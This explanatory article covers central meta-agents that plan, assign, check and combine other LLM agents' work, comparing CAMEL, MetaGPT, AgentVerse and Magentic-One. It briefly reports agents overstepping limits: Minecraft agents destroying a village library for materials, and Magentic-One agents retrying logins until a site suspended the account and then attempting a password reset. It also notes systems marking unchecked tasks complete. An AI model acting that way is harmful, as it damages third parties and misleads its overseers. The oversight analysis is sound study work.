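# Central meta-agents in LLM multi-agent systems: how one agent combines and checks the work of others, and what this means for oversight

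## What a central meta-agent is and what it does

A central meta-agent is an AI agent that directs other AI agents, called workers. It takes a task from a user, splits it into parts, assigns each part to a worker, reads their results and writes the answer. *Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, recommends this arrangement for complex tasks whose parts can't be predicted, such as changing many files in a program or searching many sources. The central agent is also called an orchestrator, lead agent, controller, planner or coordinator, and the workers are also called subagents, delegates or execution agents.

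In a hypothetical case, a credit analyst asks whether a company can repay the debt due next year, and the meta-agent divides the question among three workers. The filings worker reads the company's published financial reports to find how much debt is due. The news worker looks for recent events that could affect repayment, and the cash-flow worker calculates how much cash the company will have. The true figures are $480 million of debt and $310 million of cash, so the company is $170 million short unless it can borrow more.

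The debt table in the filing gives amounts in thousands of dollars, but the filings worker misses this. It finds the entry "480,000" and reports a debt of $480,000 instead of $480 million. The news worker reports that the company is in talks with its banks, but gives no amounts. The cash-flow worker returns the correct $310 million. If the meta-agent accepts all three reports, it will tell the analyst that the company can repay its debt more than 600 times over.

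Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a similar error in an illustrative supply chain. An agent that forecasts demand misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent trusts the forecast and places rush orders for the materials. No agent between the two checks the figure. A meta-agent does sit between other agents, where it can either catch a wrong figure or pass it on with its approval.

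### Agents, tokens, context windows and traces

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By itself it only produces text. Reid and colleagues define an LLM agent as a model plus the software that lets it carry out tasks on its own, such as tools, communication protocols and memory. Anthropic describes agents more simply, as models that typically use tools in a loop.

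A tool call is one pass through that loop. The model writes a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step. The filings worker might make one call to search for the annual report, another to open it and a third to fetch the page with the debt table.

Developers measure all this text in tokens. A token is a small chunk of text, about three-quarters of a word by the estimate in Dartmouth's *AI Tokens General Guide*. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text used in training. The instructions, messages, tool descriptions, tool results, and the model's own reasoning and answer all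 take up room in the window. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words by Dartmouth's estimate.

Each agent in a multi-agent system normally has its own context window. The pages that the filings worker opens go into that worker's window, but the meta-agent's window may receive only the worker's report, which could be a few lines that include the $480,000 figure.

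The trace is the full record of a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which also calls it a "transcript" or "trajectory", says it includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. When several agents work together, a trace can also show the work that one agent delegated to another, as in the dashboard described in OpenAI's *Tracing*. The filings worker's trace contains the page with the words "in thousands" above the table, but the worker's report does not. The trace therefore contains proof of the mistake, but the meta-agent may never open it.

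Anthropic also distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. A booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

Words such as "planning" and "reasoning" are shorthand in this field. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that the model produces text people would associate with planning if a person had written it, not that the process behind the text resembles human thought. The same caution applies to "judging" and "checking".

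### The four jobs

A meta-agent can decompose a task into sub-tasks, assign each one to a worker, verify the workers' results, and aggregate them into one answer. Verifying means deciding whether the results are correct and complete enough to accept.

In the debt example, decomposition produces the three sub-tasks, and assignment matches them to the three workers. To aggregate the reports, the meta-agent compares the debt with the cash and considers whether the talks with the banks change the picture. It can catch the error during verification. A debt of $480,000 looks odd for a company with $310 million in cash, so the meta-agent could ask the filings worker to check the table again.

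Descriptions of the role differ most on verification. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems*, name two primary responsibilities, decomposing the query and assigning the sub-tasks. Anthropic adds synthesising the results, but describes evaluation as a separate pattern, in which one model call writes a response and another criticises it in a loop. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, include checking in the role and describe the orchestrator as catching workers' errors before they spread. Whether a central agent checks workers' reports depends on how its developers have built and instructed it, so it may combine reports that nothing has checked.

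Li and colleagues also explain why a system would need a central agent. Some earlier systems followed fixed operating procedures, which their designers based on the experience of human professionals in one kind of work, such as software development. A system that must handle many kinds of task cannot rely on one such procedure, so it needs a component that writes a new one for each query.

### The formal definition

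Li and colleagues write the planning step as a function:

P(Q, D, A) = {(q₁, A′₁), (q₂, A′₂), …, (qₘ, A′ₘ)}

P is the meta-agent and Q is the user's query. A is the set of the n available agents, A₁ to Aₙ. D is the set of their descriptions, d₁ to dₙ, each of which outlines what one agent can do. The right-hand side is the plan, a set of m pairs. In each pair, qᵢ is a sub-task and A′ᵢ is the agent that will carry it out. The prime shows that the meta-agent picked the agent for that sub-task, so A′₁ need not be A₁.

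Each chosen agent then produces a response to its sub-task:

rᵢ = A′ᵢ(qᵢ)

The responses r₁ to rₘ together serve to generate the final answer to Q.

Suppose five agents are available for the debt question: the three workers, a translator and an agent that draws charts. Then n is 5. The meta-agent needs only three sub-tasks, so m is 3, and the translator and the chart agent stay idle. The first sub-task, q₁, is to find the debt due next year. A′₁ is the filings worker, and r₁ is its report of $480,000.

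The descriptions D are important in this definition because they are usually the only information the meta-agent has when it chooses a worker. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent for common-sense questions whose description doesn't say how far its knowledge extends. A meta-agent that needs the melting points of tin and copper cannot tell whether to ask it.

The right way to split a task also depends on which agents are available. One example is a query about how much tin, added to 100 kg of copper, would lower the mixture's melting point to 800 °C. The melting points of tin and copper have to be looked up first, and Li and colleagues recommend a separate search for each metal because a search agent may handle a combined request badly. An agent that could handle both metals in one request would not need the extra split.

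The definition contains no test of the responses, so a wrong r₁ enters the final step in the same way as a correct one. Li and colleagues add ways to test and revise the plan, but a sound plan would not have prevented the error in the debt example, where the right worker received the right sub-task but misread a table.

### Five topologies and their costs

The topology of a multi-agent system is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. Kim and Liu, who work at Google Research, compare a single agent with four ways of connecting several. A few quantities determine how many LLM calls each arrangement needs:

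- k is the largest number of steps that one agent takes, with one LLM call per step.
- n is the number of agents that do the work, leaving out the meta-agent.
- r is the number of rounds in which the meta-agent hands out work and reads the results.
- d is the number of rounds of debate, where agents discuss the task among themselves.
- p is the number of rounds of direct messages between workers in a system that also has a meta-agent.

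The last column of the table uses three workers, four steps each, and two rounds of every kind (n = 3, k = 4, r = d = p = 2).

| Topology | Who talks to whom | LLM calls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody; one agent does everything | k | 4 |
| Independent | Workers send results to a final combining step and never to each other | n × k + 1 | 13 |
| Centralized | The meta-agent talks to every worker; workers do not talk to each other | r × n × k + r | 26 |
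| Decentralized | Every agent can talk to every other | d × n × k + 1 | 25 |
| Hybrid | The meta-agent talks to every worker, and workers exchange some messages directly | r × n × k + r + p | 28 |

In each round of the centralized system, three workers make four calls each, and the meta-agent makes one call to read their reports and decide what to do next. That is 13 calls per round, or 26 over two rounds. A fourth worker would add eight calls over the two rounds, and a third round would add 13. The formulas describe how the number of calls grows, so a real system may need a few more, for example to write the first plan.

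The figure of 4 calls for the single agent is too low for a fair comparison, because one agent doing all three workers' steps would need about 12. One round of central coordination uses one more call than that, and two rounds use roughly twice as many as the single agent.

Waiting time is calculated differently because the workers in a round can run at the same time. In each of the two rounds, the analyst waits for four worker steps and one meta-agent step, for a total of 10 calls in sequence, compared with 12 for the single agent.

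The topology also determines which agents could notice the wrong debt figure. A single agent has the figure and its source table in the same context window, if the table still fits. In the independent arrangement, no worker sees another's result, and nothing checks one result against another. In the decentralized arrangement, the cash-flow worker could question the $480,000 directly. The centralized arrangement leaves this to the meta-agent, the only agent that sees all three reports. A hybrid system allows both kinds of checking but requires more messages.

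Reid and colleagues see this concentration as both convenient and a weakness. Workers under a central orchestrator generally do not see the full task, so they cannot compensate if the orchestrator divides it poorly or chooses the wrong specialist. The orchestrator's limitations therefore become those of the whole system. Kim and Liu's measurements show that the best topology depends heavily on the task.

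### Arrangements that resemble a meta-agent

A voting rule also turns several outputs into one, but it uses ordinary code to do so. In Anthropic's voting pattern, several model calls attempt the same task and a program combines their outputs, for instance by counting how many calls flag a piece of code as unsafe. A program couldn't count votes in the debt example because the three workers answer different questions. Anthropic also describes a pattern in which code runs a fixed set of different sub-tasks in parallel. A meta-agent instead chooses the sub-tasks itself after reading the query.

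Agents can also coordinate through a shared message board. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this design a shared message pool and distinguishes it from a centralized one. Its example of a pool is MetaGPT, a software development framework in which agents post messages to a common space and read from it as needed. Its example of a centralized design is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent collects the intermediate results and directs the others. On a message board, the filings worker would post its $480,000 figure, and any other agent could use it without it being approved first. The paper also describes hierarchical systems, in which higher-level agents coordinate those below them, so there may be several levels of coordinators.

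A human supervisor can work alongside a meta-agent, and the two are easy to confuse because both approve work. Reid and colleagues note that people may act in these systems as supervisors, domain experts or partners. Anthropic describes agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they get stuck. Without such a pause, only the meta-agent, a language model, approves the filings report, and the credit analyst may first see the debt figure in the finished answer.

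Some researchers, such as Xu and Tai (2026) in *Meta-Agent*, define a meta-agent as an agent that constructs other agents for a given task. Their system takes a description of the task, specifies each agent it will need, and generates the agents' instructions and tool settings. For a programming exercise, it created four agents: one to analyse the specification, one to plan the solution, one to write the code and one to check it. Li and colleagues' meta-agent, by contrast, chooses among agents that already exist. Its closest equivalent in Xu and Tai's system is the coordinator, a separate component that assigns the sub-tasks once the new agents are ready.

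## How CAMEL, MetaGPT and AgentVerse assign planning, work and checking

CAMEL, MetaGPT and AgentVerse, all published in 2023, are frameworks in which several LLM agents share one task. CAMEL pairs a planner with a worker in a conversation. MetaGPT passes a software project through five agents in a fixed order. AgentVerse recruits a group of agents for each task and has an evaluator check their work. None of the three has a pure central meta-agent, because none has a single agent that divides the task, assigns the parts, checks the results and combines them.

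The scores in the three papers come mostly from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which newer models overtook long ago. Readers can still use the scores to compare different arrangements of the same model.

### CAMEL: a planner and a worker in conversation

Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) designed *CAMEL* to replace the person who normally steers a chatbot through a long task. A person still supplies a rough idea and chooses two roles. In their main example, the idea is a stock-trading bot, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer.

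An agent called the task specifier first turns the idea into a concrete task. In the example, it proposed a bot that monitors social media for positive or negative comments about a stock and trades on the results. The researchers added this step because people often struggle to write a precise task in a field they don't know. The step also lets a model make real decisions about the task, such as using social media here, which the person hadn't mentioned when asking for a trading bot.

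Two other agents then carry out the task. The "AI user", here the stock trader, plays the part of the customer. It plans the work and gives one instruction at a time. The "AI assistant", here the programmer, answers each instruction with a solution. Li, Hammoud and colleagues write the exchange as four equations:

Mₜ = {(I₀, S₀), …, (Iₜ, Sₜ)}

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)}

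I is an instruction, S is a solution, and the subscript t is the turn number. M is the conversation so far, U is the AI user and A is the AI assistant. In the trading example, I₀ is the instruction to install the necessary Python libraries, and S₀ is a list of libraries with the commands that install them. The AI user reads this pair and writes I₁, an instruction to write code that imports the libraries. The assistant reads the first pair and the new instruction, and writes the code as S₁. The new pair then joins the conversation, and the cycle repeats.

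The AI user never has to write a complete plan, because it chooses each step after reading the assistant's full solution to the last one, not a short report of it. The planning function of Li, Xie and colleagues instead returns the whole list of sub-tasks at once.

A model must process the whole conversation so far before writing each new message, so the total amount of text read grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. If all messages are equally long, the agents read 190 messages' worth of text in a conversation of 20 messages, and 780 in a conversation of 40.

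The AI user also decides when the work is finished. It ends the conversation by sending an end-of-task marker, which it is told not to do until the assistant's responses have solved the task. The same agent therefore sets the steps and approves the results, and it relies only on what it has read in the conversation, so it could declare the trading bot complete even if nobody had run the code.

Four other conditions also end a conversation:

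- The AI user gives no instruction for three rounds.
- The assistant starts giving instructions.
- Either agent reaches its token limit.
- The conversation reaches 40 messages.

These conditions stop conversations that have gone wrong or become too expensive, whether or not the task is complete.

They respond to failures that Li, Hammoud and colleagues saw in their runs. Sometimes the assistant began to give instructions and the AI user followed them, which the researchers call role flipping. Sometimes the assistant only repeated the instruction, or promised to act and then didn't. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye endlessly, and a few of these agents wrote that they were stuck in a loop but still couldn't leave it.

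Role flipping was possible because the two agents differed only in their instructions. Both ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and nothing in the software gave one authority over the other. The researchers responded by adding instructions that told the assistant never to flip roles, to begin every answer in a fixed format, and to end it by asking for the next request.

CAMEL can also use an optional critic as a second judge. When the critic is on, the AI user and the assistant each generate several options for their next message. According to a guide by CAMEL-AI, the open-source project behind the framework, the critic picks one option and explains its choice to both agents. A person can take the critic's place. Choosing among the options cannot correct an error they all share, although the critic may point it out in its feedback.

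CAMEL-AI reports some gains from the critic, but notes that self-consistency, which takes a majority vote among several answers from one model and needs no critic, remains a strong baseline for many tasks.

Li, Hammoud and colleagues evaluated the basic pair by comparing CAMEL's solutions to 100 tasks with single answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. People preferred CAMEL's solution in 76.3% of 453 votes and the single answer in 10.4%, and rated the rest as draws. However, CAMEL had no aggregation step of its own. GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5-Turbo, condensed each conversation into one final solution before the vote, and part of CAMEL's lead may come from that rewriting. The votes also measured which answer people liked better, and the researchers left programming tasks out of the human vote because people find code hard to judge without running it.

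### MetaGPT: a fixed sequence of roles

The "meta" in MetaGPT stands for meta-programming, or writing programs that write programs, and not for a meta-agent. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, modelled the framework on a software company. They took the standard operating procedures that such companies follow and wrote them into the agents' instructions. The plan at the highest level is therefore the work of the human designers, who fixed five roles and their order:

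1. The Product Manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, which includes user stories and a list of required features.
2. The Architect turns the requirements into a technical design, with a list of files, data structures and interfaces.
3. The Project Manager divides the design into tasks, treating each code file as a separate one.
4. The Engineer writes the code.
5. The QA Engineer, responsible for quality assurance, writes tests and fixes bugs.

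MetaGPT's Project Manager looks most like a meta-agent because it divides and assigns work. But it can only divide what the Architect has already designed, and it does not collect the finished code or decide whether to accept it.

MetaGPT's agents exchange documents and diagrams in set formats instead of chatting. Hong and colleagues compare free conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. They also wanted to avoid idle talk between agents, such as questions about lunch. A set format makes it harder to leave out a required item, but the item can still be wrong. For example, an agent could enter $480,000 in a field for "debt due next year" when the correct figure is $480 million.

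All documents go into the shared message pool described earlier. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of documents its role needs and starts work once it has received everything it depends on. For example, the Architect follows the Product Manager's requirements but has little need for the QA Engineer's documents. Because the subscriptions determine which documents each agent receives, no meta-agent has to read every message and pass it on.

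In the first versions of MetaGPT, language models reviewed code by reading it, and they missed some errors. Hong and colleagues attribute this to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false text. A reviewer that only reads a program has to predict what the program will do, and if the prediction is wrong, the reviewer can approve code that crashes when it runs. Running the code produces an error message that doesn't depend on the reviewer's prediction.

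The researchers therefore had the Engineer write small tests for its code and run them. If a test fails, the Engineer looks at the error, compares the code with the requirements and the design, and tries again. It stops when the tests pass or after three retries. Running the tests is an external check, although a language model still decides what to test.

One of the paper's examples shows why that choice matters. The request was for a colour meter that displays the colour values on the screen as it moves. The generated test file has one test that checks that the starting colour is black, and another that sets the colour to white and checks that the program returns white. Neither checks whether the values update as the meter moves, which was the main requirement.

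Running tests still improved the results. With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, and 87.7% of MBPP, a benchmark of 427 short Python tasks. Hong and colleagues found that the test loop added 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval, or about 7 problems, and 5.4 points on MBPP, or about 23 problems.

The test loop may explain most of MetaGPT's advantage over a single model on these short problems. The researchers used 67% as GPT-4's baseline on HumanEval, a figure from OpenAI's report. In their own runs, GPT-4 averaged 81.2% once they extracted the code from its replies properly. MetaGPT without the test loop scored about 81.7%. The runs may differ in other ways, but the small gap suggests that the extra roles and documents, such as the requirements document, contributed little to writing functions this short.

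The roles had more to do on larger programs. On two software tasks, an Engineer alone produced unusable code that scored 1 out of 4 and needed 10 human corrections. Adding the Product Manager, the Architect and the Project Manager raised the score to 4 and cut the corrections to an average of 2.5, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. The difference is large, but two tasks are too few for a reliable estimate.

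Hong and colleagues also tested the loop on seven larger tasks, including small games. The main benefit was that the number of human corrections fell from 2.25 to 0.83. Average executability rose only from 3.67 to 3.75 out of 4, and the system used 27% more tokens.

People can start, watch and stop a MetaGPT run, but the MetaGPT paper lists two further controls as a key challenge: letting users interrupt an individual agent and letting them choose where it should start. A user who spots a wrong requirement while the Engineer is already working would need these controls.

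### AgentVerse: recruiting a team and evaluating its result

*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) has a model choose the roles and divides the work into four stages: recruitment, decision-making, execution and evaluation. If the evaluation finds a problem, the process returns to recruitment.

In AgentVerse's first stage, an agent called the recruiter (Mᵣ) takes the goal (g) and puts together a group of experts (M), written as M = Mᵣ(g). The recruiter writes a description of each expert it wants, and these descriptions become the new agents' instructions. The researchers set the number of experts themselves, using four for programming problems and two for maths.

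The group then decides what to do. In the horizontal structure, every agent contributes a decision, and a function f combines them into one:

A = f({aₘᵢ})

Here aₘᵢ is the decision of agent mᵢ, and A is the decision of the group. The function f could be a summary or a vote. Chen and colleagues used this structure for tasks that needed several tools, where the agents first had to agree on who would do what. An additional agent then summarised the discussion into a sub-task for each participant.

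The vertical structure has one solver and one or more reviewers. The solver proposes an answer, the reviewers criticise it, and the solver revises it. They repeat this until the reviewers agree or they reach a set number of rounds. The result is the solver's last version, a*ₖ, where k is the number of revisions. AgentVerse used this structure for maths and programming, which need a single answer.

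After the group has carried out its decision, an evaluator compares the new state of affairs with the goal:

r = R(s_new, g)

R is the evaluator, s_new is the state after the group has acted, and r is written feedback. For maths problems, the evaluator marks the answer as right or wrong and explains why. If it marks the answer as right, that answer becomes final. Otherwise, the feedback goes to the recruiter, which can change the group's members before the next round. A person can also be the evaluator, but the researchers used an agent in their benchmark experiments.

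One test request was for the rules of the 24-point game, a program to solve it, and some similar games. Players of this game combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The agents divided the work, but one of them, Charlie, failed to look for similar games. The evaluator detected the omission, and the group added the similar games in the next round. A single agent given the same request left them out of its final answer.

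The 24-point request was one of ten that Chen and colleagues wrote for this experiment and marked by hand. AgentVerse completed nine and the single agent completed three. In six of its seven failures, the single agent stopped before it had met all the requirements, a mistake an evaluator can catch by comparing the answer with the request. The marking was fairly generous, though, since one of the nine successes is a comparison of three cars in which the group reports that it could not find the price of the Tesla.

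Chen and colleagues compared three setups on benchmarks to separate the effect of the group from the effect of the other stages. In the first, a single agent reasoned step by step. The "solo" setup added recruitment, execution and evaluation, but left the decision to one agent. In the "group" setup, several agents made the decision together.

| HumanEval, problems solved | Single agent | Solo | Group |
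|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 74.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4 | 83.5% | 87.2% | 89.0% |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so GPT-4 solved 137 of them without the additional stages, 143 with them, and 146 when several agents also held a discussion. The GPT-4 runs also included an agent that wrote tests for the code, and the evaluator saw the results. The six-problem gain from the additional stages may therefore come as much from running the code as from the evaluator's judgement. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which ran without the test-writing agent, solved one more problem with the additional stages.

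The group did worse than the solo setup in three comparisons. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the group scored 80.8% in maths against 82.4% for the solo setup, and it scored 92.3% against 93.6% in a writing task that required certain words. With GPT-4, it scored 95.2% in maths against 96.0%. The group did better in the remaining comparisons, including those on logic puzzles and conversation.

Chen and colleagues found that an agent running on GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes abandoned a correct answer after another agent wrongly criticised it. This caused roughly 10% of the group's errors in maths. The group got 19.2% of the maths problems wrong, so these cases amount to about 2% of all problems, enough to account for its 1.6-point deficit.

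The researchers did not see this pattern with GPT-4, so the small drop in GPT-4's maths score must have another cause or be due to chance. They had already limited the maths group to two agents because extra reviewers made wrong criticism more likely. More checking helps only if the checkers are right often enough and the agent they criticise can tell good advice from bad.

An evaluator can also miss harm that its criteria do not cover. Chen and colleagues had groups of agents make objects in the video game Minecraft. Some agents attacked others or destroyed a village library to obtain materials faster. The feedback in these experiments consisted of each agent's inventory and its completed or failed sub-tasks, so a book made from a stolen shelf would look the same as one made from gathered materials.

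### Later versions of CAMEL and MetaGPT

Both CAMEL and MetaGPT have since gained a coordinator. In November 2024, CAMEL-AI's *We have added the Workforce module* (2024) introduced a hierarchical system with a coordinator and a task planner above the workers. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, describe how such a system handles a task:

1. The planner splits the task into sub-tasks, based on descriptions of the available workers.
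2. The coordinator assigns each sub-task to a worker through a shared channel.
3. The worker carries out its sub-task and posts only the final result.
4. The coordinator collects the results and forwards them to the planner.
5. The planner writes the answer.

The planner and the coordinator together do most of what a central meta-agent does, but they leave verification to the workers, each of which decides for itself whether it has failed. If a worker reports a failure, the planner writes new sub-tasks that account for the reason. The filings worker in the debt example would report success, because it found a number in the right table.

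In Hu and colleagues' procedure, the planner can replan only a limited number of times, two by default. After that, it writes an answer from whatever results it has, even if the last attempt also failed.

Hu and colleagues compared Workforce with the 2023 CAMEL pair and a single agent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, documents and code. All systems used GPT-4o and the same tools. The single agent answered 37.58% of the questions correctly, the pair 54.55% and Workforce 60.61%. But Workforce's score counts a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Hu and colleagues don't mention multiple attempts for the other two systems, so some of Workforce's six-point lead over the pair may come from the extra attempts.

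With GPT-4o, replanning raised Workforce's score from about 43% to 54% with one round and 60% with two. Without replanning, the new hierarchy did worse than the older pair, which can adjust its plan after every message. Hu and colleagues also examined the errors of a version that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About half came from the limits of the model or its tools. Planner errors made up 21%, the largest share among the agents' own errors.

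The current software adds a separate check on quality. According to CAMEL-AI's *Camel.societies.workforce.utils*, a result passes if its quality score is at least 70 and the analysis recommends no recovery step. CAMEL-AI's *Camel.societies.workforce.workforce* describes a single analysis prompt for both failures and quality, so a language model assigns this score too. By default, the system retries a failed task up to three times and then halts the whole workforce. Developers can instead choose a pipeline mode, in which they define the tasks themselves. If a task fails in this mode, the work continues and the system passes the error information to the tasks that depend on the failed one.

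The pair of conversing agents that made up the whole original CAMEL system is now one type of worker in CAMEL-AI's *Workforce*, where it can work under a coordinator alongside single-agent workers. CAMEL-AI recommends the pair for brainstorming, debate or exploring a topic from several perspectives.

People have more ways to intervene than in the early frameworks. Developers can give any agent a tool that asks a person to clarify a request or approve an action, but the agent decides when to use it. CAMEL-AI also provides commands to pause, resume or stop the workforce, and to save its state so a run can continue later.

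MetaGPT's makers took a similar step in a commercial product, MGX (short for MetaGPT X), which launched on 19 February 2025, according to MetaGPT's project page. DeepWisdom's *What is MGX* lists a team leader called Mike, a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a data analyst. Mike coordinates tasks, according to the makers' launch text on Product Hunt, but users can also talk to the other agents directly. The named team no longer includes a project manager or a QA engineer, though the list doesn't show how the product tests its code. The company has since renamed the product Atoms, and Product Hunt's *MGX (now Atoms)* still lists the team leader.

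### The three frameworks compared

The table describes CAMEL, MetaGPT and AgentVerse as their developers presented them in 2023.

| Framework | Who plans | Who works | Who judges | What ends the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | The task specifier defines the task; the AI user chooses each step | The AI assistant | The AI user, with an optional critic (an agent or a person) | The AI user declares the task done, or the conversation breaks a rule or reaches a limit |
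| MetaGPT | Human designers fix the order of roles; the Product Manager, Architect and Project Manager fill in the details | Mainly the Engineer | The Engineer runs tests; the QA Engineer writes further tests and looks for bugs | The fixed sequence reaches its end; each test loop stops when the tests pass or after three retries |
| AgentVerse | The recruiter chooses the experts; the group decides what to do | The recruited experts | Reviewers during the discussion, then the evaluator (an agent or a person) | The evaluator accepts the result; otherwise its feedback starts a new round |

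## The loop of planning, delegating, checking and replanning

A meta-agent that writes only one plan and then combines the results cannot recover from a bad plan. Many systems therefore run a loop in which the meta-agent plans, hands out the work, reads the results, and decides whether to continue, stop or write a new plan. AgentVerse (2023) split this loop between a recruiter, a group of experts and an evaluator. In Magentic-One, which Microsoft researchers released in 2024, one agent runs the whole loop.

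### Magentic-One's two loops

In *Magentic-One*, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave their meta-agent, the Orchestrator, four workers. WebSurfer operates a web browser, FileSurfer opens and reads files, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them. The workers differ in their tools rather than in job titles like those in MetaGPT, because a "researcher" and an "analyst" might both need a browser.

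The Orchestrator keeps two written records, called ledgers. When a task arrives, it starts the task ledger with four lists:

- facts that the user gave or that the Orchestrator has verified
- facts to look up
- facts to work out by calculation or reasoning
- educated guesses

For the debt question, the company's name would be a given fact, the debt and the cash would be facts to look up, and the shortfall would be a fact to work out. A guess might be that the banks will lend the company more. Listing guesses separately lets the agents use what the model remembers from its training without treating it as established. The agents can fall back on a guess if they get stuck or run out of time.

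The Orchestrator then reads the descriptions of its workers and writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns a worker to each step. The plan is a hint that no agent has to follow exactly.

The inner loop now begins. Before each step, the Orchestrator answers five questions, and its answers form the progress ledger:

1. Has the team fully satisfied the request?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
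4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction or question should that agent receive?

A counter goes up whenever the team repeats itself or fails to make progress. In the experiments, the Orchestrator carried on until the count exceeded two, then returned to the outer loop, where it wrote down what might have gone wrong, what it had learned and what to do differently. It then updated the task ledger and revised the plan. All agents clear their context windows after each new plan, so the ledger carries the lessons of the failed attempt into the next attempt.

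The process ends when the Orchestrator decides the task is complete or the system reaches a limit on time or attempts. The Orchestrator then reviews the full transcript and the ledger, and reports an answer or its best guess. Most tasks took dozens of model calls, and some took tens of minutes and cost several dollars.

Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should speak next, and performance on GAIA questions fell by 31%. The simpler version had no ledgers, plan, loop detection or explicit instructions for the workers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ledgers contributed on their own.

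The researchers also had GPT-4o read the logs and label what went wrong. The most common label was for agents that kept repeating unproductive actions, the behaviour the counter is meant to stop. The second most common was for tasks the system marked as complete without enough checking.

Persistence can also cause trouble. During development, a configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. The loop is meant to make agents try another approach after a failure, but none of the five questions concerns whether that approach is allowed.

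### A sub-task that no worker received

Suppose the company in the debt example also has an unused $200 million credit line that it can draw on at any time. Together with its $310 million in cash, this gives it $510 million, enough to repay the $480 million debt. But the meta-agent has assigned only the three original sub-tasks, which cover the debt, the news and the cash, so no worker has the job of looking for credit lines.

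This time, the filings worker reads the table correctly and reports $480 million, and the other two workers' reports are also correct. The meta-agent combines the three reports and tells the analyst that the company is $170 million short.

No worker can repair this error. The filings worker may open the page that describes the credit line, but its sub-task is to find the debt due next year, and nothing in that sub-task indicates that the page matters. Running the workers again would only produce the same correct figures. In a centralized system, only the meta-agent and the user see the whole question, so one of them has to add the missing sub-task.

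Magentic-One's counter would stay at zero in this case, because the team never gets stuck. The Orchestrator could still find the gap when it checks whether the team has satisfied the request. But the model doing this check is the one that left the credit line out of the plan.

### Testing a plan before the work starts

One way to catch such gaps is to test the plan itself. Li and colleagues, whose formal definition of planning appeared earlier, set three requirements for a plan:

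- **Solvability:** at least one worker can fully resolve each sub-task on its own.
- **Completeness:** the sub-tasks together cover all the necessary information in the user's query.
- **Non-redundancy:** no sub-task is irrelevant or repeats another.

To assess solvability, Li and colleagues trained a small neural network, the reward model, to predict how good a worker's answer to a sub-task would be without calling the worker. Testing solvability directly would mean sending every sub-task to every worker and looking at the answers. With m sub-tasks and n workers, this takes m × n calls, or 15 for three sub-tasks and five workers.

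To make the training data, the meta-agent split a set of example queries and sent each sub-task to half of the workers. A language model then scored each response for correctness, relevance and completeness. Training reduced the average of this squared error:

(s − M(q, d))²

Here, s is the score that the response received, q is the sub-task, d is the worker's description and M(q, d) is the reward model's prediction. The reward model does not take the response as input. It learns which kinds of sub-task suit which kinds of worker.

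If the predicted score is high enough, the assignment stands. If it is too low, the reward model scores all the other workers to find a better match. If even the best worker's score is very low, the meta-agent must replan the sub-task.

In borderline cases, the system also compares the sub-task with ones that each worker has resolved before. A close match suggests that a worker has the right skills but the sub-task's description lacks some information, so the meta-agent rewrites it. If there is no close match, the sub-task is probably too complex, and the meta-agent splits it further.

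For the other two requirements, Li and colleagues added a detector, a language model instructed to review the plan. It lists the key elements of the query, matches them against the sub-tasks, and looks for overlaps and missing dependencies. They had first just told the meta-agent to write complete plans without repetition, but its plans still broke one of these two rules for more than 15% of queries.

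The system was tested on 292 questions that combine searching with arithmetic, such as how much more one car costs than another. All agents used GPT-4o.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 33.3% |
| Plain meta-agent, one worker per sub-task | 30.0% |
| Plain meta-agent, all workers try each sub-task | 35.2% |
| Full system | 43.7% |
| Full system without the detector | 36.6% |
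| Full system without the reward model | 38.7% |
| Full system without the record of past sub-tasks | 41.1% |

The plain meta-agent got about 10 fewer questions right than the same model working alone. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, but it is no evidence that splitting a task helps by itself. Of the three components, the detector made the largest difference, about 21 questions. The full system took about six times as long as GPT-4o alone.

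Training the reward model on responses scored by people instead of by a language model also raised accuracy, from 43.7% to 46.9%.

The detector might still miss the credit line. It works from the elements of the query, and the analyst asked only whether the company could repay its debt, so every part of the question already has a matching sub-task. To find the gap, the detector would have to recognise that repayment also depends on how much the company can borrow, which takes the same financial knowledge that the planner failed to apply.

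### Looking for gaps after the work

*Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers market research questions. The system divides the meta-agent's job among several components and does the main check after the workers have reported.

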